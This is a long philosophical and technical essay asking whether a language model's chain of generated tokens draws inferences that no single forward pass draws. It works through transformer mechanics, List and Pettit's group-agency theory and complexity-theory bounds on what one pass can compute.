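# Inferences Language Models Complete Only Across Generated Tokens, and Whether the Whole Sequence Holds Them

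## How a language model produces a chain of tokens, and what is claimed about it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for each possible next piece, the probability that it comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all produce their answers by repeating this computation. Each time, ordinary software picks a piece according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Many such systems write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that gives two facts correctly in reply to separate questions will often fail to combine them if it has to answer immediately, but it combines them easily after writing a line of working.

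That contrast suggests the philosophical claim that the whole sequence draws an inference that no single run of the network draws, and that the sequence therefore holds the resulting belief. Philosophers of group agency make a comparable claim about committees and courts, which they say can hold judgments that no member holds. To judge the claim about language models, we first need to know what a single run does and what it passes to the next.

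### From a text to its next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *Where is it like to be a language model?*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) puts the vocabulary of Google's Gemini at about 250,000 tokens.

Nearly all leading models are transformers. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the parts of a transformer in *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper on which part of such a system could count as a mind. A table of learned numbers, the embedding matrix, turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that handles one position at a time, combines and enriches that information. After the last block, another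 matrix converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. From here on, "layer" means a whole block, as it does in many papers.

Attention is a kind of lookup. At each layer, the network computes a key for every position, which indicates what sort of information the position has, and a value, which encodes the information itself. It also computes a query for the current position. The better the query matches an earlier position's key, the more of that position's value goes into the current vector. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of the text "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries a representation of "Michael" to the second position, where the perceptrons combine it with "Jordan" and retrieve the fact that this person plays basketball. Another attention step carries that fact to the position of "plays", and the model then gives "basketball" a high probability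 as the next word.

What comes out at the top is a set of probabilities and not yet any text. A separate program draws one token from them, which engineers call sampling, and adds it to the end. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write the whole procedure in two lines. Let f be the function from a text to its next token, and let the dot stand for joining a token on at the end:

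f⁰(x) = x

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

The text after k + 1 steps is the text after k steps with one more token, which f computes from everything before it. This f gives one definite token, while a deployed system usually draws one at random, but the structure is the same. Sloan makes a related point with a few lines of code. The loop is an ordinary computer program except for the one line that calls the network. It sits outside the network, which performs the same computation whether or not a loop surrounds it.

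### What one position can get from another

Each step draws on more from earlier steps than the sampled token. The software stores the keys and values of earlier positions in the KV cache, and every later position uses them. Beckmann and Butlin calculate the number of these connections for Llama 3 70B, an open model far smaller than the leading ones. It has 80 layers with 8 sets of keys and values in each, so with 100 earlier positions a single prediction draws on 64,000 separate connections, each carrying 128 numbers.

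Some of the information carried forward this way is not in the text. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment in which Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet. The first line, about a man who sees a carrot, ended in "grab it", and Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was already active at the line break, and attention carried it forward while Claude wrote the words before "rabbit". However, the same network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. Sloan insists that without the cache a model gives exactly the same response, only more slowly.

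The cache also carries information only upward through the layers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's definition, the state at any layer depends only on states one layer down, at the same position and at earlier ones. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a state computed at layer 20 is therefore available to later positions only from layer 21 upward. Each move to a later position uses up at least one layer, so a series of such moves must end by the top layer, whose output never enters the cache.

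Only the sampled token returns to the first layer, where it begins the next run through the whole stack. One token can carry at most log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, or about 18 bits for a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. The top-layer state that the system discards is much larger, a vector of thousands of numbers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from researchers at several AI laboratories and institutes, therefore describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through.

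How long is sufficiently long? Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated limits for Google's open Gemma 3 models. Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. For the 27-billion-parameter version they give an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T elementary operations from one token to the next, where T is the length of the text. Doubling the text adds 20 operations. A longer prompt gives the network much more to compute side by side and hardly anything more to compute in sequence, whereas each new token starts the count afresh. (Hence the theorems on problems that, under standard conjectures, no transformer can solve at every length without writing steps.)

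All this holds for the standard transformer, but researchers have built variants. Wang and colleagues train one that feeds the top-layer state back into the bottom of the stack together with the token. The design in *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) does this too, and also passes on the outputs of individual deeper layers. A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once before producing a token. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose 22 layers run twice, for an effective depth of 44. Looping makes each run deeper by a fixed factor, but as long as every round keeps its own cached keys and values, it adds no path from the top of one run to the bottom of the next.

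It is not entirely clear how far the leading systems have moved from the standard picture. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping, and replies from OpenAI researchers that the company had limited its extent. Raschka thinks the report is very likely right but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, quote OpenAI's chief scientist as putting Astra's depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". They also find that depth in models with public weights mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly. The standard picture is probably still a fair guide, though this is less certain for Astra.

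### Two meanings of "a single forward pass"

Researchers call a run of the network from bottom to top a forward pass, but they use the term for two different amounts of computation. Beckmann and Butlin count one pass per token, so a text of eleven tokens takes eleven passes through the same weights. Sloan uses the term for all the tokens going through the layers together, with one array of probabilities at the end. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise define one decoding step to cover every position in the text, although the output comes only from the top state at the last position.

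A language model can process all the positions in a user's prompt in parallel, because the whole prompt is available before the network starts and no layer depends on a higher layer. Engineers call this pre-filling. During generation, the model produces tokens one at a time, and because the earlier positions are cached, it computes only one new position at each step. The same model can later re-read the finished chain in parallel, and Beckmann and Butlin note that it then reproduces practically the same internal states. It could not have written the chain in parallel, because each token had to exist before the next computation could use it.

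Whether a model completes an inference in one pass depends on what "pass" means. Suppose a network works out one fact at the third position of a question, then uses the cached result at the last position to find a second fact, which it gives as its answer. The network did all of this in one pass in Sloan's sense. If each position counts as a separate pass, it split the work between two, even though it wrote nothing in between.

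In this report, a forward pass is one run through all the network's layers at one position, which produces a probability for each possible next token. The parallel reading of the prompt is the computation of all its positions together. If a model answers immediately, it computes the first token of its answer from that reading alone. A chain is the sequence of tokens a model generates on the way to an answer, together with the forward passes that produce them. The chain of thought is the chain's text.

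Experimenters mostly compare a model's immediate answers with its answers after written steps. If a model cannot combine two facts while processing the whole prompt in parallel, no single pass within that processing combines them either. A success is harder to interpret, because the computation may have been spread across several token positions.

### The spouse of the performer of *Imagine*

The standard test case is a question that takes two facts to answer, which researchers call a two-hop question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Answering it requires the facts that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse, but the question names neither person. Researchers call the unstated middle term, here Lennon, the bridge entity.

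Asked for the spouse of the performer of Imagine, a model that may take steps writes something like "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono", while a model that must answer at once has to begin with Ono's name. Models often fail when they must answer at once, even when they get both of the underlying facts right, though Balesni and colleagues see signs that the gap shrinks as models get larger.

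The mechanics suggest one way this could fail. Earlier research, on which Balesni and colleagues rely, indicates that a transformer stores a given fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the network retrieves the performer of *Imagine* at layer 20 but stores the identity of Lennon's spouse at layer 10. By the time it has a representation of Lennon, the computation has passed the layer that could use it. Later positions don't help, because layer 10 can't receive anything from layer 20 there either. Once the model has written "John Lennon", however, the name enters the next pass at the first layer and goes through layer 10 like any other word. Experiments are needed to test whether the order of storage actually causes the failures.

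In the written version, one pass uses the question to give "John" a high probability. A later pass, with "John Lennon, whose spouse is" already in place, gives "Yoko" a high probability, and could do so without any mention of *Imagine*. The individual passes show two separate retrievals, and the combination of the two facts seems to appear only when one looks at the sequence.

### The argument

Put formally, the claim about sequences rests on four premises.

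1. No single forward pass draws the inference from the two facts to the answer.
2. The sequence draws it.
3. An inference that a whole draws, and that none of its parts draws, belongs to the whole.
4. Whatever draws an inference holds the attitudes in it.

So the sequence holds attitudes.

An attitude is a state such as believing, judging or intending, directed at a proposition, such as that Yoko Ono is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*. On a common understanding, to infer something is to come to believe it on the strength of other things one believes, so the fourth premise can look almost like a definition. Researchers can use proofs and experiments to study what a pass can or cannot do, but attributing the inference to the whole sequence is a philosophical step. The comparison with groups is relevant to that step because some theorists of group agency defend an autonomy thesis, the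 view that a group agent's attitudes are not readily reducible to those of its members.

The claim that the sequence holds attitudes is compatible with single passes holding some of them too. A chain-level attitude in the strict sense would belong to the whole chain and to none of its passes. The conclusion about Ono is a better candidate than the belief that Lennon performed *Imagine*, because one pass may be enough for that belief.

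Most writers who ask where a mind might be in these systems start from what persists through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin list four candidates from the existing literature: the model as an abstract function, a particular piece of hardware running it, the "virtual instance" (the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware), and the philosopher David Chalmers's "thread", which continues even when a different model takes over the conversation. They favour the virtual instance because attention carries belief-like and intention-like representations, such as the one for "rabbit", from position to position. They are answering the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks no lasting subject spans successive passes because the psychological connection between them is too weak.

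Sloan comes nearest to addressing the four premises. He considers the idea that the passes form a cooperative society, like honey bees, where the organism is the swarm rather than the single bee. He rejects it because, he argues, a single pass, in his sense of the term, is coherent and useful by itself, and people would eagerly consult a model that could only ever return one token. Such a model would have to answer the question about *Imagine* without generating any other tokens first.

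## What group-agency theory asks for before it credits a group with its own judgments

Sloan's reason for rejecting the comparison with a swarm would not settle the question for the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who have developed an influential account of group agency. They study courts, committees, company boards and political parties. Each member is a coherent thinker who could give useful answers alone, but List and Pettit argue that the group can still hold judgments of its own. Their argument starts from a fact about counting votes.

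List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, treat judgments as yes-or-no. A person can judge that rain is 70 per cent likely, but nobody judges to a degree of 70 per cent that it will rain. The results below concern judgments in this sense, not degrees of confidence.

### Consistent members and an inconsistent majority

In *Groups as fictional agents*, a critique of List and Pettit, Moen (2023) gives an example in which three people have to decide on three propositions: p, "if p then q", and q. Anyone who accepts p and the conditional must also accept q.

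| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three members are consistent. A accepts both premises, p and "if p, then q", and the conclusion, q. B accepts p but denies the conditional, while C accepts the conditional but denies p, so both can reject q without contradicting themselves. However, a group that adopted the majority view on every question would be inconsistent, because it would accept both premises and reject the conclusion.

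This happens because each majority is a different pair of people. A and B carry the vote on p, and A and C carry the vote on the conditional. Only A belongs to both pairs, and one person out of three can't carry the vote on q.

Legal scholars noticed the problem before philosophers did. In an example that List and Pettit take from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his behaviour would breach such a contract. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. Most of the judges therefore find a valid contract and most find a breach, but two of the three think the defendant is not liable. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive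 dilemma, since it can arise wherever people form a joint view on connected questions.

In a more extreme case from the same paper, the employees of a company they own have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective, and the loss of pay is bearable. There are three employees, and each rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore gets two votes out of three, but all three employees reject the pay sacrifice.

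### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule of a certain broad kind can solve this problem. They assume a group of at least two people and an agenda that includes at least two independent propositions P and Q, the conjunction "P and Q", and the negation of that conjunction. They also assume that each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed, which are three standards of rationality. Her judgments are complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, she accepts either it or its negation. They are consistent if she never accepts both a proposition and its negation. They are deductively closed if she accepts everything on the agenda that follows from what she accepts.

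The theorem concerns procedures that turn the members' judgments into a set of group judgments and meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure accepts every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments from the members.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments with one another.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

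No procedure that meets all three conditions always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Majority voting, a two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule and even a rule that lets the minority win all meet the conditions, so each must sometimes fail to produce such judgments.

In the proof for three members, the first accepts both P and Q, the second only P, and the third only Q. P, Q and "not both P and Q" then have two supporters each. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat propositions with the same number of supporters alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, closure requires it to accept "P and Q" as well, which contradicts "not both P and Q". If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a proposition it has rejected.

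The same proof works for any odd number of members from three up, because adding one member who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both gives each of the three propositions one more supporter. In a group with an even number of members, half may accept "P and Q" and half may accept its negation. The group would then have to accept both "P and Q" and its negation, or neither.

(List and Pettit call a set inconsistent only if it contains both a proposition and its negation. By that definition, the majority in the first table goes wrong on closure, because it accepts two premises without accepting what follows from them. The contradiction appears once the group adds q. This section uses "inconsistent" in the ordinary sense, for propositions that cannot all be true.)

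The result resembles the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings of options. List and Pettit (2004) compare their theorem with established results about preferences in a sequel, also titled *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*.

To avoid contradiction, a group therefore has to give something up. It can give up universal domain if its members' views converge enough. For example, if an odd number of members can be ordered from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition all stand on one side of its opponents, the majority's judgments match those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent. A group can also give up anonymity and let one person decide, or give up completeness and leave some questions open. Or it can give up systematicity by deciding some propositions first and using those decisions to settle the others. This last option matters most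 for the idea that a group has judgments of its own.

### Two procedures, two verdicts

Under a premise-based procedure, members vote on the premises and the group accepts whatever follows. The group in the first table accepts p and the conditional, and therefore q, although only A accepts q. Under a conclusion-based procedure, members vote directly on q, and the group rejects it. The group then cannot accept both premises, and Moen notes that it needs a further rule to decide which to give up. In the contract case, the same judges with the same views would find the defendant liable if they voted on the premises, but not liable if they voted on the conclusion.

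Some of the examples support the idea of a group judgment better than others. In the first table, the premise-based procedure gives the group exactly A's set of judgments, so a sceptic could say that A's view prevailed and the group made no judgment of its own. The court's judgments likewise match those of its third judge. But under a premise-based procedure, the employees collectively accept a pay sacrifice that each of them rejects, so no employee holds the group's set of judgments. Their case is the closest model for a chain-level attitude in the strict sense.

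In these cases a group settles several questions at once, but the problem also arises when a group settles them one after another. List and Pettit describe a political party that announces in January, after a majority vote, that it will cut taxes, and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other government spending. Its earlier announcements are on record and limit what it can now say without contradicting itself, but a majority of its members may still oppose the spending cuts.

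### How the members' judgments fix the group's

One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. Everyone in this debate agrees that a group's judgments supervene in some way on what its members think and do. In the simplest version, proposition-wise supervenience, the members' judgments on a proposition q would fix the group's judgment on q. List and Pettit argue that this cannot hold in general for a rational group, and that the supervenience must be setwise, meaning that the members' judgments on many propositions together fix the group's judgment on any one of them.

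Two courts that vote on the premises illustrate the difference. The judges in the first court vote as above. In the second, one judge again finds a valid contract and a breach, but the other two find a breach and no valid contract.

| Court | Votes for a valid contract | Votes for a breach | Judges who think him liable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Liable |
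| Second | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Not liable |

The judges' opinions on liability are the same in both courts, one for and two against, yet the verdicts differ. To work out either verdict, someone who knew those opinions would also need to know how the judges voted on the contract and the breach, and which procedure the court used, since a conclusion-based procedure would have cleared the defendant both times.

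List and Pettit draw the autonomy thesis from this. *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (Flanagan 2017) quotes a passage from their book *Group Agency* (2011) in which they write that a group agent's attitudes "are not readily reducible to the attitudes of individuals". The word "readily" matters because they also hold that a group's agency depends entirely on how its members behave and how they are organised. They deny that one can go through the group's judgments one at a time and match each with what the members think on that point. They compare such matching with trying to understand a person's behaviour neuron by neuron, which would miss patterns that are plain when we think of the person as having beliefs and desires.

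Setwise supervenience is a fairly weak property, however. A spreadsheet that computes the court's verdict from the votes on the contract and the breach has it too, and nobody thinks the spreadsheet judges the defendant liable. List and Pettit also require an agent to have beliefs about its environment, goals for how that environment should be, and the capacity to act on both. A group therefore has to act on its judgments and keep them reasonably consistent as new questions come up. The voting results show that it can't do this by adopting its members' majority view on each question. Whether a group that does it some other way has a mind of its own is a separate question.

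### Being rational and reasoning

How a group keeps its judgments consistent also matters. In *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007), Pettit distinguishes being rational from reasoning. An agent is rational to the extent that its attitudes fit the evidence and each other, and its actions fit its attitudes. Many animals are fairly rational simply because of how they are built. A dog that runs to the door when it sees its owner pick up the lead has attitudes that fit together well, but it need not have thought about whether they do.

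On Pettit's account, reasoning is something an agent does on purpose to become more rational. People can think about propositions as well as about the world. They can ask whether two propositions are consistent, or whether a third follows from them, and use the answer to correct their beliefs.

The word "so" indicates this extra step. Someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, may come to believe q just because her mind works that way. She is rational, but she has not reasoned in Pettit's sense. Someone who thinks "p; if p then q; so q" also believes that the premises support the conclusion, and she accepts q in light of that belief.

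She can do this only if she has access to what she already accepts, so Pettit requires that a reasoner have feedback on its existing commitments. This is usually easy for an individual, but a group has to arrange it. The party in List and Pettit's example can avoid contradicting itself in September by luck, but to do so by reasoning, it needs a record of its January and June decisions, and somebody has to compare the new proposal with that record before the vote becomes final.

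List and Pettit describe one way to arrange this, the straw-vote procedure. Members first take a provisional vote on each new question. If the result conflicts with what the group has already accepted, they list the possible revisions and vote on which to make. In the first table, the members would accept p and the conditional, provisionally reject q, notice the conflict, and then decide whether to give up p, give up the conditional or accept q. Whichever they choose, the group has changed its judgments because of a logical relation between them.

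A group that uses the premise-based procedure never needs to notice a conflict, because the order of its votes makes its judgments consistent. A clerk could work out the result without understanding the propositions. Flanagan similarly says that a fixed rule of this kind guarantees consistent attitudes but not rational ones, since the group has not reflected on the conflict. On Pettit's distinction, such a procedure can help make a group rational, but the group does not reason just by using it.

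Even under the straw-vote procedure, it is less clear that the group itself reasons. Each step that calls for understanding, such as noticing the conflict or comparing the revisions, happens in somebody's head. Moen thinks this shows that there is no need for a group mind. List and Pettit see the members in this process as parts of a group mind that reflects on its own attitudes. The results about voting are compatible with either description.

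### Attitudes weaker than belief

Sylvan (2012), in *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, argues that List and Pettit's central argument is invalid. A redundant realist thinks that groups really have beliefs, but that facts about these beliefs add nothing to what we could already say about individuals. List and Pettit reject this view because a group must often believe things that few of its members personally believe, and because its belief in one proposition must often "depend on" its members' attitudes to other propositions.

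Sylvan replies that the first of these is compatible with a neat reduction. A group's belief in a proposition may consist in its members having a weaker attitude than belief toward that proposition. After a premise-based vote, for example, B and C still don't believe q, but they may be willing to let q stand as the group's position and to act on it when they speak for the group. If the group's belief in q consists in all its members accepting q in this way, it matches their attitudes proposition by proposition. Sylvan points out that theories of this kind are popular in the literature on joint belief, and that List and Pettit never discuss them.

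He also finds an ambiguity in the argument and thinks the ambiguous claim is true only on an irrelevant reading. The ambiguity is most likely in the phrase "depend on". B accepts q as the group's position because of the votes on p and the conditional, so the group's belief in q depends on those votes for its origin. But the belief need not consist in them, just as a child depends on its parents for its existence without consisting of them.

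A defender of List and Pettit could reply that members do not always have the weaker attitude. Outvoted members may not know the result or may refuse to go along with it, and a court's ruling stands even if a dissenting judge never accepts it in any sense. This reply seems right for formal bodies with binding rules, but less so for the informal groups that theories of joint belief were mostly designed for. Either way, one has to show both that no member believes what the group believes and that the members have no weaker attitude to the same proposition that would account for the group's belief.

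### How anyone knows what a group thinks

Flanagan defines reductionism as the view that members' attitudes determine a group's intention according to a rule, such as majority. On his reconstruction, List and Pettit argue from results about voting that the group intentions people talk about cannot all be both fully rational and determined by such a rule. They assume that these intentions are rational, and so conclude that some of them follow no rule. Flanagan objects that the argument also needs an unstated premise, that people can identify a group's intention without relying on a rule that connects it to the members' votes.

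He thinks the premise is false. We mostly learn what a person intends from what she says, without needing to know anything about her brain. When a spokesman reports a prime minister's intention, he is passing on what she told him. But a group's spokesperson can learn its intention only through what its members say. Somebody has to work out what the members' votes add up to, which requires knowing the rule. If every group intention that people can identify is therefore determined by a rule, the dilemma leads to the opposite conclusion, that some group intentions are not fully rational.

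Flanagan supports this by pointing to how lawyers talk about courts. They attribute a decision to the court when a majority of judges vote for the outcome, even if the published opinions show that majorities on the underlying issues point the other way. In the 1949 case of National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer, Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in his dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". The result was still treated as the Supreme Court's decision. Flanagan suggests that we hold groups to a lower standard than individuals. We would hesitate to attribute an intention to a group that preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, but we don't insist that a group's decisions fit its beliefs.

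The evidence from courts is strong because it shows that people attribute decisions to groups whose reasons conflict. The claim about testimony is more doubtful. Someone can learn a company's policy by reading its board's minutes without knowing how the board votes. Flanagan could reply that the minutes have authority only because somebody applied the rule earlier, but this seems less plausible for a church or a party whose position emerged from years of discussion.

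Flanagan's reductionism is also compatible with a group holding a judgment that none of its members holds. He argues that rules determine every identifiable group attitude, but the premise-based procedure is itself a rule, and under it the employees collectively accept a pay sacrifice that each of them rejects. His argument does call into question whether we can assume that the group is rational.

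### Fictions and strategic voters

Other critics accept the results about voting but deny that groups literally have beliefs. Pettit (2014) argues against several versions of this view in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin regarded talk of group agency as a convenient shorthand. Thomas Hobbes held that a group was an agent "by fiction" because it could speak only through an authorised person or assembly, and the majority of an assembly spoke for all of it. International relations theorists often model states as having beliefs and desires to help predict what states will do, without supposing that a state has a mind.

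Pettit grants that some talk of this kind is metaphorical, for example when people say what the bond market wants. Against Hobbes he uses the discursive dilemma: the majority can't be the voice of the whole assembly on connected questions, because it may contradict itself. Against the idea that group agents are merely useful for prediction, he relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that anything we can successfully interpret as an agent is one. If we understand and predict a group's behaviour best by attributing beliefs and desires to it, there is nothing fictional about those beliefs and desires. (List has since taken a more cautious position, on which successful interpretation is only good evidence that a group is an agent.)

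Moen objects to this defence using another of Dennett's principles, that we should attribute no more intelligence or rationality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. List and Pettit accept this principle, but Moen argues that groups don't meet its standard, because individuals control what the group ends up judging.

Members can manipulate the result by setting the agenda. If B sets it and most wants the group to reject q, B can put q alone to the vote. If B cares more about the group accepting p, B can put all three propositions on the agenda and use the premise-based procedure. Members can also misreport their views. Under the premise-based procedure, B and C can block q by voting against premises they actually accept. Economists have proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, every procedure except dictatorship can be manipulated through agenda-setting or insincere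 voting.

(In Moen's example, B and C vote against both p and the conditional. These votes are consistent only if "if p then q" means more than that p is not true without q. If that were all it meant, rejecting p would commit them to accepting the conditional.)

Moen concludes that the members' preferences determine the result, whichever procedure the group uses. If members B and C care most about the premises they accept, they vote sincerely under the premise-based procedure and vote for the conclusion, q, under the conclusion-based one, so the group accepts q under both procedures. If they care most about blocking q, the group rejects it under both.

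However, this depends on B and C having the same kind of preference. Suppose B cares most about blocking q, and C cares most about the conditional. Under the conclusion-based procedure, C votes for q alongside A, and the group accepts it. Under the premise-based procedure, B joins C in voting against p, and the group no longer has the premises it needs to derive q, so the procedure again makes a difference. Moen can still say that individuals' beliefs and preferences, together with the rules they face, explain the outcome in both cases, because he treats the procedure as part of the members' environment. List and Pettit treat it as part of the group, and it isn't obvious what would show which side is right.

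In Moen's strongest example, all three members believe p, but B and C vote against it because they want to stop the group from accepting q. The group therefore rejects something that every member believes. This is puzzling if we treat the group as an agent with its own view of the evidence, since the evidence for p was plain to everyone, but what B and C wanted explains the result.

His argument relies on the members being agents who care about the result and can anticipate each other's votes. He says the comparison with neurons fails here, since neurons do not act strategically. The argument therefore gives no reason to dismiss a whole whose parts lack such preferences, and a network's forward passes presumably lack them. Showing that such a whole is redundant would require a different explanation of its behaviour in terms of its parts.

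### Three tests

Moen's example also shows why one test isn't enough. A group that rejects what all its members believe clearly holds a different judgment from theirs, and its judgments may also be consistent, but its members' motives still explain everything it did. A case for attributing a judgment to a whole and not just to its parts should therefore meet three tests.

1. The whole makes a judgment on some proposition that differs from its parts' judgments on that same proposition. In view of Sylvan's objection, the parts should also lack any weaker attitude to the proposition in which the whole's judgment could consist.
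2. The whole keeps its judgments consistent with one another, so that what it has accepted limits what it goes on to accept, and conflicts lead to revision. For the whole to count as reasoning in Pettit's sense, it must also have access to its earlier commitments and draw its conclusions in the light of how they are related.
3. Attributing the judgment to the whole explains or predicts something that we could not explain or predict from a description of the parts and how they are connected.

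## What mathematics proves about one pass and about many

The first premise of the argument about sequences was that no single forward pass draws the inference from the two facts to the answer. Experiments can make this plausible for particular models and questions. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, provides proofs for some problems that no choice of weights would let a transformer answer in one pass on inputs of every length.

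The proofs apply to the parallel reading of the whole prompt, so their limits also apply to each pass within that reading. They don't cover every problem that is hard for models to answer immediately. For example, they don't cover the question about *Imagine*.

### Problems sorted by depth

Complexity theorists often model a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to serial depth. Because each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and theorists study how fast size and depth grow with n.

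Three of the five classes of problem discussed here, AC0, TC0 and NC1, are defined by circuits whose size may grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³.

| Class | What a solution may use | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of fixed depth, whose AND and OR gates take any number of inputs | Does this string contain a 1? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which give 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 | Is the number of 1s even? |
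| NC1 | Circuits with two-input gates and depth proportional to log n | Is "(true or false) and not false" true? |
| L | A program with working memory proportional to log n | If one arrow leaves each point, does the trail from A reach B? |
| P | A program with running time polynomial in n | What does this circuit output? |

Each class contains the ones above it, provided that a simple program can generate the circuits. AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, because no AC0 circuits can tell at every input length whether the number of 1s is even. No one has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, although most theorists expect that it is.

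### Why an immediate answer falls within TC0

A transformer has the same number of layers whether the prompt is ten tokens long or ten thousand. Within a layer, most of the arithmetic involves one position or one pair of positions, and the network can do it for all of them in parallel. Only attention has to add contributions from the whole text, and majority gates can add n numbers in a fixed depth. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore compute one layer, and stacking the layers multiplies that depth by a constant.

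Merrill and Sabharwal build on their earlier work, where they proved along these lines that TC0 contains every problem a fixed-depth transformer can solve without written steps. They assumed that the network's numbers have about log n bits of precision, just enough to represent a position in the text or an average over all positions.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that rounding complicates the proof. Real hardware rounds after each addition, so the order of adding can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. The usual fast circuits for long sums assume that the order doesn't matter.

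Li and colleagues avoid this in two cases. If the precision stays constant as the text grows, the transformer's immediate answers fall within AC0, the smallest class in the table. If the precision grows with log n and the numbers are fixed-point, the answers fall within TC0. They left the question open for floating-point numbers whose precision grows with log n. Both proofs allow the network's vectors to grow polynomially with the length of the text, so widening the network at that rate doesn't take its answers outside these classes.

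Deployed models calculate with 16 or 32 bits however long the text is, so strictly speaking the AC0 bound is the one that applies to them. But that bound mainly reflects the fact that a network with fixed precision can't count correctly once the text is long enough. The TC0 bound seems more relevant to reasoning, because it limits even networks that can count.

### Composing permutations of five objects

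A permutation rearranges objects, and we can write a permutation of five objects as five digits. For example, 21345 means "take the object in second place, then the one in first place, then the other three in order". The task is to read a list of permutations, apply them in turn, and give the final order of the objects. Suppose the list is 23451, 21345, 12354, 51234, and the objects start in the order 12345. If we treat each arrangement as one token, a model that writes the order after each step produces the following:

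| Pass | Latest running product | Next permutation in the prompt | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12345 | 23451 | 23451 |
| 2 | 23451 | 21345 | 32451 |
| 3 | 32451 | 12354 | 32415 |
| 4 | 32415 | 51234 | 53241 |

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can do this for lists of any length. Their theorem covers every machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. Here the states are the 120 arrangements of five objects.

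At each step the pass has to find out which permutation comes next. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over a start marker and the tokens written so far, and picks up the value 1 from the marker and 0 from everything else. The average is a fraction such as 1/3, so it reveals how many tokens the model has written. The network then has to match this count with a position in the prompt. It represents a number q by the direction of the vector (q, 1, −q, −1), scaled to length 1. The inner product of two such vectors, for q and k, is

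(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 only if q = k. A second head can therefore attend to exactly the right place and fetch the permutation there. The latest running product is already at hand, because it is the token that enters this pass at the first layer. A perceptron combines the two, which amounts to looking up one of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries in a table.

Every pass does this same small job. The fourth pass outputs the final order, but it only combines one more permutation with a running product of the first three. If the list had a million entries, the last pass would have no more to do than the second.

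If a fixed-depth transformer could compose lists of permutations of five objects in one parallel pass, whatever their length, then TC0 would equal NC1. In 1986 the computer scientist David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in NC1. Fixed-depth circuits can translate any NC1 problem into such a list, and composing the list gives the answer. We could join the translating circuit to a circuit that simulates the transformer. The combined circuit would still have fixed depth, so TC0 would contain every problem in NC1.

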